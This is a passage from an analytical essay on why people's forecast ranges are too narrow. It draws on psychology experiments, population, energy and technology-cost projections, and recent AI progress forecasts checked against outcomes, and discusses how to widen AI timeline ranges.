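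On questions whose answers were percentages, the experts' ranges contained the true answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the true answers, but they were also narrower, which nearly cancelled out the gain in coverage.

On questions about quantities, the experts' ranges contained the true value slightly more often than the students' ranges did (43% against 36%). This was largely because the students did badly on the technology questions, where the true values averaged more than 27 billion. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that novices struggle to make their ranges wide enough when the numbers are so large. The same problem could affect estimates of training compute, although thinking in powers of ten may help.

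Experts are still worth consulting. If the errors and widths of someone's ranges both shrink by a third, coverage stays the same, but the average interval score also falls by a third, and lower scores are better. It is a mistake, though, to expect experts to be well calibrated. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth 75% of the time.

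National security officials have shown similar overconfidence on a related task, estimating the chances that statements are true. One statement was "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined". For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 of these judgements from 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners.

Friedman asked officials for probabilities, not ranges, so the results do not show how wide their ranges would have been. The tasks are related, because stating a 90% range means giving a 90% chance that the truth lies inside it. But people who state a range choose its ends themselves, while Friedman's officials judged statements that someone else had written.

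When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 58% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. The officials averaged 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They could tell to some extent which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped.

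The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys. The officials' questions may have been unusually hard, though. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so an easier survey might have found less overconfidence.

### Why are the ranges too narrow?

The oldest explanation is anchoring. People start from a best guess, move outwards to find a low and a high value, and stop too soon. If so, asking for a best guess first should make the range narrower. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, since one study found narrower ranges and another found wider ones. Selvidge's results count against anchoring, because people who gave the middle percentiles before the extremes had a surprise index of 8%, compared with 16% for those who started with the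 extremes. When Soll and colleagues told some participants the true median, which should have been a strong anchor, those participants gave distributions no narrower than other people's.

Peter Juslin and other psychologists have proposed that people judge spread from a small remembered sample. Someone asked for the population of an unfamiliar city might recall a few similar cities and use the smallest and largest as the ends of the range. If the person recalls n cities at random, the chance that another city from the same group falls within that range is:

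(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With four cities, the chance is 60%. Reaching 90% would take 19, which is more than most people are likely to think of.

The sampling explanation predicts less overconfidence when people judge the probability of a range that someone else chose, because the share of remembered cities that falls within such a range matches the true share on average, however few cities the person recalls. Seaver and colleagues' results fit this prediction. The sampling explanation can also explain why experts are about as overprecise as novices, if experts know more cases but can't bring many more to mind at once.

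However, a small sample usually covers too little of the true spread, and its centre is usually off. In an experiment with 960 people, Soll and colleagues found evidence of only the second problem. Each question divided a quantity, such as commuting times in Atlanta, into five bands. Half the participants estimated the share of people or homes in the most common band, whichever band that was. Their average estimate was 42%, and the true figure was 41%, so they had a good sense of how spread out the quantities were.

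The other participants chose the band they thought most common, then estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it. They said 41%, but the true figure for the bands they chose was 28%. They didn't allow for the chance that they had chosen the wrong band. Suppose someone thinks that 40% of commuters are in the most common band and is 70% sure which band it is. If they chose the wrong band, it might contain 15% of commuters. They should then give a probability of 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 15%, or 32.5%.

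People took some account of their doubts, since those who were less confident in their choice of band gave lower probabilities. But those who were very confident gave probabilities above the typical estimate for the most common band, which makes no sense, because doubt about which band is most common can only lower the probability. Soll and colleagues think people average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should combine them. An AI forecaster could make a similar mistake by reporting the spread of outcomes from a model without widening it for the chance that the model is wrong.

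People may also state narrow ranges because they want to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000–$520,000, which misses the price, over one of $200,000–$800,000, which includes it but is of little help to a buyer. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this preference can explain why people look much more overconfident when they state ranges than when they answer in other ways.

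If people give up some accuracy to be informative, they should not fully believe their own ranges. Several studies that McKenzie and colleagues cite support this prediction. When researchers asked people how many of their ranges contained the truth, the answers fell between the stated probability and the actual coverage. This suggests that people knowingly trade some accuracy for informativeness, but are also more confident than they should be. The preference for informative answers also cannot explain Mannes and Moore's results, because their participants did not state ranges.

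The remaining explanation is that people fail to imagine other outcomes. They think of one plausible story and look for reasons to believe it. If so, people should give too much probability to whichever possibility a question mentions. Friedman tested this with pairs of opposite statements. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they came to 110%.

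Asking people separately for the low and high ends of a range improves coverage. A failure to imagine alternatives could also explain this result, because each question makes people look for reasons the value might be extreme. But two questions may also bring more examples to mind, as the sampling explanation would predict, so the result does not favour either explanation.

Anchoring has the weakest support of the four explanations. The other three each explain some of the results and could all operate at once. If people narrow their ranges to be informative, asking them for probabilities instead should help. It would help less with a forecaster who hasn't considered that their whole approach might be wrong.

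### From trivia to specialists' forecasts

Trivia experiments test whether people recognise the limits of their knowledge. They are weaker evidence about people who regularly make the same kind of judgement and learn how accurate they were. The technology professionals in McKenzie and colleagues' study knew their industry but did not estimate its statistics for a living.

Weather forecasters judge uncertainty for a living, and some are very well calibrated. In Murphy and Winkler's two experiments, forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature. The actual temperature fell outside 27% of the ranges in one experiment and 21% in the other, close to the ideal of 25%. Professional auditors also did fairly well in a study of account balances, where their 98% ranges contained the true balance 93% of the time. However, the researchers had trained them in stating probabilities and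 let them revise their answers, so their auditing experience may not explain the result.

Experience and feedback do not always prevent overconfidence. Another group of weather forecasters, who predicted temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, had a surprise index of about 30%. An expert who forecast attendance at two cinemas for more than a year saw the outcome each time but improved only in the first few days. That expert's 50% ranges contained the actual attendance 37% of the time. In a study of exchange-rate forecasts, experts' single best predictions were more accurate than informed novices', but both groups' 90% ranges contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time.

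People's ranges seem to become more overconfident as they forecast further ahead. Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students run a simulated factory and forecast events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The surprise index was 7% for one day, 24% for two and 32% for three. The students had less information about more distant events but did not widen their ranges enough. The experiment lasted 17 simulated days, so it cannot show whether the pattern continues over the decades that AI timelines cover.

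Specialists who work carefully on a forecast may also do much better than people answering a survey. Friedman's officials gave quick, intuitive answers. But Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made as part of their work, and found the analysts underconfident. An AI forecast that takes months of research and is checked by several reviewers may resemble those intelligence forecasts more than it resembles answers to trivia questions.

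The trivia results give little guidance on how much to widen a specialist's ranges. If 90% ranges contain the truth half the time and errors follow a normal curve, the ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide, but that figure depends heavily on the questions and the format. The experiments do show that knowing a lot about AI is not, by itself, a reason to trust someone's ranges. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such practice in life.

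## Population, energy, technology and economic projections checked against outcomes

Government agencies and international bodies regularly publish projections of population, energy use and economic growth. Specialists may spend months on these projections, and many include a low and a high figure that anyone can later compare with what happened.

### Shlyakhter's data

Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, compared the errors in such projections with the errors in physical measurements. For the measurements, he calculated how many standard deviations the earliest value of each quantity was from the most recent one, which he treated as the true value. The electron mass recommended in 1961, for example, was 3.3 standard deviations from the 1990 value. He kept only pairs of values in which the newer uncertainty was at most a quarter of the older one. This left 79 pairs for elementary particles,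 185 for the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering.

Between 15% and 30% of these errors exceeded two standard deviations, compared with the 5% expected under a normal distribution. About 5% exceeded four, roughly 700 times the expected share. In one example of routine work, a laboratory remeasured the uranium in about 200 soil samples from around a former nuclear plant in Ohio. Relative to the stated uncertainty, the new results differed from the old ones about as much as in the nuclear physics data.

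The population data were United Nations projections, made in the early 1970s, of the 1985 populations of 164 countries. For energy, Shlyakhter used projections for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 in the US Department of Energy's *Annual Energy Outlook*. Each of the three sets covered about 180 series, such as energy use in one sector of the economy.

Neither body attached a probability to its low and high figures, so Shlyakhter assumed 68%, which makes half the distance between them one standard deviation. If the central figure was not in the middle, he used a separate standard deviation for each side. Suppose the low, medium and high projections for a country are 9, 10 and 12 million people, and the actual population is 15 million. The standard deviation on the high side is 2 million and the error is 5 million, so the normalised error is 2.5. If the forecaster had meant the figures as a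 90% range, the standard deviation would be 1.2 million and the normalised error 4.1. Assuming 68% therefore makes the forecasters look less overconfident than assuming 90% would.

Even so, the projections did much worse than the measurements. On the curve Shlyakhter fitted to the projections, about a third of errors exceed three standard deviations. Projections for the 37 industrialised countries, which generally had better data, did only slightly better than those for the rest. Energy projections for broad sectors of the economy were no more reliable than those for narrow ones. Projections made closer to 1990 had somewhat smaller errors, but their ranges were also narrower, so the normalised errors hardly changed.

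### The errors that Shlyakhter left out

Shlyakhter excluded the largest errors from his analysis. His 1994 paper includes only the 114 countries whose population ended up within ten standard deviations of the projection. *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, his companion paper, includes 133 and mentions unexpected international migration as one cause of the extreme errors. He left out either 30% or 19% of the countries, depending on which count is right. He also dropped 144 of the 544 energy projections, or 26%. He argued that errors this large come from using the wrong model rather than from misjudging its inputs.

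A researcher can reasonably make that distinction afterwards, but a forecaster cannot know in advance which projections rest on a wrong model. Leaving these cases out makes the record look much better than it was. Shlyakhter's curve, fitted to the remaining projections, puts only about 2.5% of errors beyond ten standard deviations. By the same curve, setting the low and high figures about eight times as far from the central one should give 95% coverage. If 5% of the retained countries still fell outside these wider ranges, the ranges would have covered only 66% to 77% of all 164 countries.

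Some of the extreme errors may be less serious than they look, because dividing a modest error by a very narrow range gives a very large normalised error. In a few energy series the low and high projections were identical, so Shlyakhter could not calculate a standard deviation. In others they were probably almost identical, because the scenarios varied something, such as economic growth, that had little effect on that series.

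The outcomes are also not fully independent. All the population projections were for 1985 and all the energy projections were for 1990, so one unexpected event, such as the collapse in oil prices in 1986, could have caused errors in many of them at once.

### How an unknown multiple produces an exponential tail

In Shlyakhter's model, as in Hanson's, the true standard deviation is an unknown multiple of the stated one. Call the multiple t. If t were known, the normalised error x would follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of t. Shlyakhter assumed that experts never overstate their uncertainty, so t is at least 1, and that larger multiples become rarer along half of a normal curve:

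f(t) = (1/u) × √(2/π) × exp(−(t − 1)² / 2u²), for t ≥ 1

The parameter u measures how much the multiple varies. When u is 0, every stated standard deviation is right and the errors are normally distributed. The average multiple is about 1 + 0.8u.

To find the chance of an error larger than x, we average over all the possible multiples:

S(x) = ∫ f(t) × erfc(x / t√2) dt, from t = 1 to infinity

Here erfc(x / t√2) is the chance that a normal error exceeds x when its standard deviation is t.

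An error can be very large because it is unusual for an ordinary multiple, which has a probability of roughly exp(−x²/2t²), or because the multiple itself is unusually large, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2u²). The most likely cause is a combination of the two. The product of the probabilities is largest when t² = ux, where it equals exp(−x/u). The chance of a large error therefore falls exponentially with x, whereas on a normal curve it falls exponentially with x², which is much faster.

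For u of 1 or more and x of 3 or more, Shlyakhter gives a convenient approximation:

S(x) ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

He found that a u of about 1 fits the physical and environmental measurements and a u of about 3 fits the population and energy projections. Setting S(x) to 5% gives a 95% limit of 3.0 × (0.7u + 0.6). The table shows what these values imply.

| | Normal curve (u = 0) | Measurements (u = 1) | Projections (u = 3) |
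|---|---|---|---|
| Average multiple | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Outcomes within one stated standard deviation | 68% | 45% | 30% |
| 95% limit, in stated standard deviations | 1.96 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| Widening factor for a 95% range | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Widening factor for a 99% range | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

Shlyakhter puts the 95% limit of the exponential curve at 3.8. The factor of 2.0 for measurements matches what Bailey later found for nuclear physics.

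The model is less convincing near the middle of the distribution. It rules out multiples below 1, which implies that only 45% of physical measurements fall within one standard deviation of the truth, but Bailey found that nuclear physicists' 68% ranges were nearly right. Shlyakhter's data are also not enough to tell whether the tail is exponential. A Student-t curve, which Bailey and Hanson preferred, has a similar shape out to several standard deviations and becomes much heavier only beyond that, where Shlyakhter had removed the data. The model is most useful for 95% ranges and probably understates the risk of more extreme errors.

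### Ranges built from past errors

An analyst can ignore a forecaster's stated range and build a new one from the forecaster's past errors. Suppose an agency has published 30 five-year forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 10%. The analyst centers a normal curve with that standard deviation on the agency's latest five-year forecast. Statisticians call the resulting range an empirical prediction interval. The method needs no theory about why forecasts fail, but it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

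In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested this method on 18 quantities from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, including the price of oil and total electricity sales. They built ranges from earlier forecast errors and tested them on the 2003 to 2014 editions, except 2009. They also found that, on average, only 14% of actual values fell between the outlook's own highest and lowest scenarios. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on the forecast, those scenarios would have to be almost six times as far apart to contain 68% of outcomes.

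The Energy Information Administration, which publishes the outlook, does not present its scenarios as probability ranges. Each scenario changes only one or a few assumptions, so the scenarios differ less than they would if they allowed for several assumptions being wrong at once. It is unfair to call the forecasters overconfident on this evidence alone, but a reader who treats the scenarios as the likely range of outcomes will be badly misled.

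Normal curves based on past errors beat the scenarios for all 18 quantities, on a score similar to the interval score, and were the best of the four methods Kaack and colleagues compared for nine of them. A method that copied the exact pattern of past errors, including any bias toward forecasting too high or too low, was best for only two. Correcting the forecast for past bias usually made it worse, because the bias did not persist.

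Errors grew quickly with the length of the forecast. The table shows the standard deviation of the errors in editions from 1982 to 2016. Price errors are factors, so 1.8 means a typical price forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.8.

| Quantity | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum consumption | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Natural gas consumption | 4% | 10% | 13% |
| Oil production | 5% | 14% | 14% |
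| Natural gas price | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Oil price | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

A 90% range for the oil price ten years ahead, built this way, runs from about one-fifth of the forecast to about five times the forecast. This width accurately reflects the agency's record of forecasting oil prices, though the range may look useless to a planner.

### Technology costs and the growth of error over time

The costs of some technologies have fallen by a steady percentage each year for decades. The best-known case is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for such trends on 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A general version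 of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, was nearly as accurate.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the ranges around technology cost forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk that changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock with standard deviation K, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the trend from m years of past changes and extends it τ years ahead.

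The forecast error has two parts. The future shocks add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and a forecaster who extends it for τ years multiplies that error by τ. The total is:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The next table shows the resulting standard deviation as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Trend known exactly | Trend estimated from 20 years | Trend estimated from 5 years |
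|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10.0 |

Shocks cause most of the forecast error over short periods, but the estimated trend causes most of it over periods longer than the record, and the error from the trend grows in proportion to time. A forecaster with five years of data must also estimate K from those years, which doubles the expected squared error relative to what the estimated K implies. If that forecaster looks ten years ahead and allows only for future shocks, the stated ranges will therefore be less than half as wide as they should be.

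Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting known costs as if from various dates in the past. They made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew about as the theory predicted as the forecasts reached further ahead, once they allowed for shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next. They found little sign of heavy tails beyond those caused by estimating K from so few data.

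Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, got similarly good results for Wright's law with 51 products. However, they assumed that the forecaster already knew how much of each product companies would make, which real forecasters don't know.

These results suggest that a simple statistical model can produce reasonable ranges for exponential trends if the modeller counts every source of error. But Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies with hindsight. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. Someone forecasting in the 1960s would not have known to leave nuclear power out. For several decades, experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

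Technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger shocks. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, K is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. With ten years of data, a 90% range for a technology's cost ten years ahead extends a factor of roughly 1.5 either way if the cost falls by about 5% a year, and roughly 19 if it falls by about 40% a year. The date at which the faster technology reaches a given cost is less uncertain, though, because a factor of 19 is about six years of progress for that technology, while a factor of 1.5 is more than eight years of progress for the slower one.

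### Experts compared with models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested the two main ways of producing such ranges. For six energy technologies, it compared ranges that experts had stated in earlier years with ranges generated by applying Wright's and Moore's laws to the data available at the time, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The model-based ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central estimates were closer to it. The experts had better information than the models used, but apparently did not use it well enough to make up for stating ranges that were too narrow. Their ranges for 2030 costs were also generally narrower than the models'.

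Both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in a way that the experts did not expect and the past data did not reflect. The error was partly in the central estimates, and one shared cause may explain most of it. The researchers caution in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from the climate research centre CMCC, that they studied one period and a set of correlated technologies. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

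Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to turn these ratings into a range for how fast costs will fall. In tests on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Wide ranges overlap more easily, so this does not show that the ranges were calibrated.

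### Economists who state probabilities

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has run in the United States since 1968, asks economists to divide 100% probability among bands for quantities such as inflation and economic growth. In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), Campbell and Moore found that the economists were on average 53% confident but were right only 23% of the time. They were this overconfident even though they forecast the same quantities every quarter and soon learned the results.

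The average of all the respondents' distributions has a better record. In 1997, Diebold, Tay and Wallis examined this average for inflation and found that it was too wide in the later years of their data, giving too much probability to large surprises. Averaging the distributions of forecasters who disagree produces a wider distribution than most of them stated individually. But inflation was unusually calm in those later years, and the same distribution might have looked too narrow in the 1970s.

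### Which record is closest to AI?

The technology-cost record is the best guide for the parts of an AI forecast that extend a measured trend, such as the price of computing power. Farmer and Lafond's data include transistors, memory chips and hard disks, whose costs fell by 35% to 45% a year. AI forecasters often have only a few years of data and want to look further ahead than the record goes back. Farmer and Lafond's formula covers this case, and it implies that error in the trend itself should be the larger part of the uncertainty.

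The resemblance is weaker for training compute. It has grown about fourfold a year for much of the past decade, faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. Much of that growth came from companies spending more, and spending can stop growing for reasons that have little to do with technology.

Farmer and Lafond could compare the cost of a unit of electricity across decades, but they had no good way to adjust for the improving quality of television sets. AI's abilities are even harder to measure because there is no agreed unit for them.

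Forecasters also cannot infer from past trends how much compute AGI needs. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in equipment that makes hydrogen from water, a young technology with little cost history. Equally defensible models gave materially different cost projections even when they assumed the same rate of learning. A range from any one of them would have left out the uncertainty about which model to use.

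Shlyakhter excluded between a fifth and a third of his projections, and he attributed these cases to wrong models. They may be the best evidence here of how often that kind of uncertainty matters. The share for AI could be quite different, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be lower, since demographers had far more past cases to learn from than AI forecasters have.

None of these records covers forecasts of an unprecedented event decades ahead, which is what AI timelines are. Most of the published projections that researchers have scored looked less than 15 years ahead, and the longer technology forecasts are reconstructions that nobody made at the time. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to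 score.

The record of past forecasts is a better reason to widen the ranges of AI forecasts at both ends than to move them earlier. Some energy technologies arrived sooner than forecasters expected, but nuclear power fell short of expectations for decades. Kaack and colleagues also found that past bias was a poor guide to future bias, even when the same agency forecast the same quantities.

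## AI forecasts that have come due

Researchers can already check some short-term AI forecasts against outcomes, but few of the forecasters published ranges. Most gave only a median, which researchers can use to test the centre of a forecast but not the width of its range. If outcomes exceed the medians much more than half the time, the forecasts were centred too low.

### Medians for the end of 2025

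Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 took part. The research organisation Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened. The first five rows of the table are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
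| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

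The survey's median forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 points too low for Cybench. Five of the seven outcomes exceeded their median forecasts. If each outcome independently had a 50% chance of doing so, five or more would exceed their medians 23% of the time, so the survey is weak evidence that respondents' forecasts tended to be too low.

The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was accurate partly because OpenAI announced, while the survey was open, that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, an essay on LessWrong, that score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Forecasts then rose sharply. The RE-Bench outcome is uncertain because it comes from one model's results on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other recent models might have scored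 higher.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey question gave an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Everyone who relied on the outdated figure shared the error it caused. If forecasters multiplied the figure they saw by the growth they expected, the outdated figure accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and unexpectedly fast growth for another 1.4.

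Forecasters in the survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. If the probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, all three increases would happen 12% of the time. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic scientific training.

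### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Readers can compare many of its figures with what happens, but the scenario describes a single course of events, so this comparison too tests only the central forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compared the pace of actual AI progress with the scenario's in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A quantity that takes a year to change as much as it does in six months of the scenario has a pace of 50%. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% in July. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives 70% to 90% for mid-2026. At 75%, fifteen months of actual progress correspond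 to about eleven months of the scenario.

The grade depends on how the graders average. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category averages because almost half of the individual predictions are about computing power.

Todd points out that the scenario showed the course the authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median. When a distribution over dates is skewed to the right, the most likely date comes before the median, so the authors should have expected progress to run somewhat behind the scenario. A pace below 100% therefore does not necessarily mean that they were too optimistic. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year that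 month.

### Forecasts that test width

Some sets of ranges can be shown to be too narrow before anyone knows the outcome. The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI's future. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer falls within more than half of them. If the readers' best guesses and their individual uncertainty both followed normal curves, the standard deviation of the guesses must have been about 2.4 times the one implied by a typical reader's range.

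Smaller disagreements are compatible with good calibration. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel of experts about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If both followed normal curves and the split were exactly even, an outcome in the middle of the experts' guesses would fall inside 90% of their 90% ranges. The panel's ranges may still be too narrow, but this amount of disagreement does not prove it.

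The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier short-range tournaments. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

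| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Probabilities like these roughly indicate how wide a group's uncertainty range was. If each one is the chance that AI would do at least this well, an outcome falls outside the group's 80% range when the group gave it less than 10%, and outside the 90% range when the group gave it less than 5%.

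Forecasts made by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has written widely on AI timelines, allow a similar test. In January 2026, Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas. One was a task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and the other was a harder task with about a 20% chance. If AI manages the first but not the second, the outcome falls inside what amounts to a 60% range. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives Cotra's own scoring in August:

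- **Video games:** inside the range. AI had completed two Pokémon games but could not match a practised player of Slay the Spire 2.
- **Game design:** probably inside the range. AI could probably make a simple visual novel, but not a high-quality adventure lasting ten hours.
- **Mathematics:** above the range, at least in spirit. AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad and produced results that might merit a top journal, though critics doubted that it could write the paper.
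- **Logistics:** probably still below the range. Cotra found no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish.
- **Video:** still below the range. AI had not quite managed a coherent four-minute film, but Cotra expected it to do so by December.

Todd, a member of the institute's panel, published results for five forecasts with ranges but did not state what probability the ranges were meant to cover.

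| Forecasts | Range | Inside if calibrated | Actually inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, four AI achievements | 80% (implied) | about 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Domain experts, four AI achievements | 80% (implied) | about 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Superforecasters, four AI achievements | 90% (implied) | 3 or 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Domain experts, four AI achievements | 90% (implied) | 3 or 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
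| Cotra, five areas | 60% (implied) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 by August 2026 |
| Todd, five quantities | not stated | unknown | 3 of 5 by October 2026 |

None of these results shows overconfidence as severe as in the worst trivia experiments, where 98% ranges missed the true answer almost half the time. But the samples are tiny, and the four tournament achievements all depended on the same advances in language models. The implied ranges also come from pooled group forecasts, which are usually more cautious than a typical member's.

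### When the outcome is itself uncertain

Scoring a forecast assumes that the outcome can be measured accurately. One of the most popular quantities in AI forecasting is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

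METR publishes wide 95% ranges for its time horizon measurements. It first put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, at 50% success, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the figure was about 5 hours. The figure for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a range of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours, to about 3.5 hours. Both revised figures are inside the original ranges, but this is a lenient test because most of the tasks stayed the same, and any error they cause would affect both the original and revised figures. If measurements are this imprecise, a forecast of a time horizon can be judged right or wrong partly by luck.

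### Mathematics

AI has exceeded forecasts by the most in mathematics. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions of which mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its models, that settles a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

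| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast for a Millennium Prize problem |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | autumn 2023 | 50% by 2050 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers in a later survey | December 2024 | median of about 2054 |
| The institute's expert panel | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. Todd reports that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems. The 2023 medians missed by even more than these dates suggest, because Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, solving a Millennium problem was arguably feasible by September 2025, two years after the survey.

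The combined range may have been wide enough despite such a large error in the median. For AI that outperforms people at every task, the same survey's combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the forecast for Millennium problems had a similar shape, it put the chance of a solution within three years at a little under 10%. The outcome would then fall outside the 80% range but could fall inside the 90% range.

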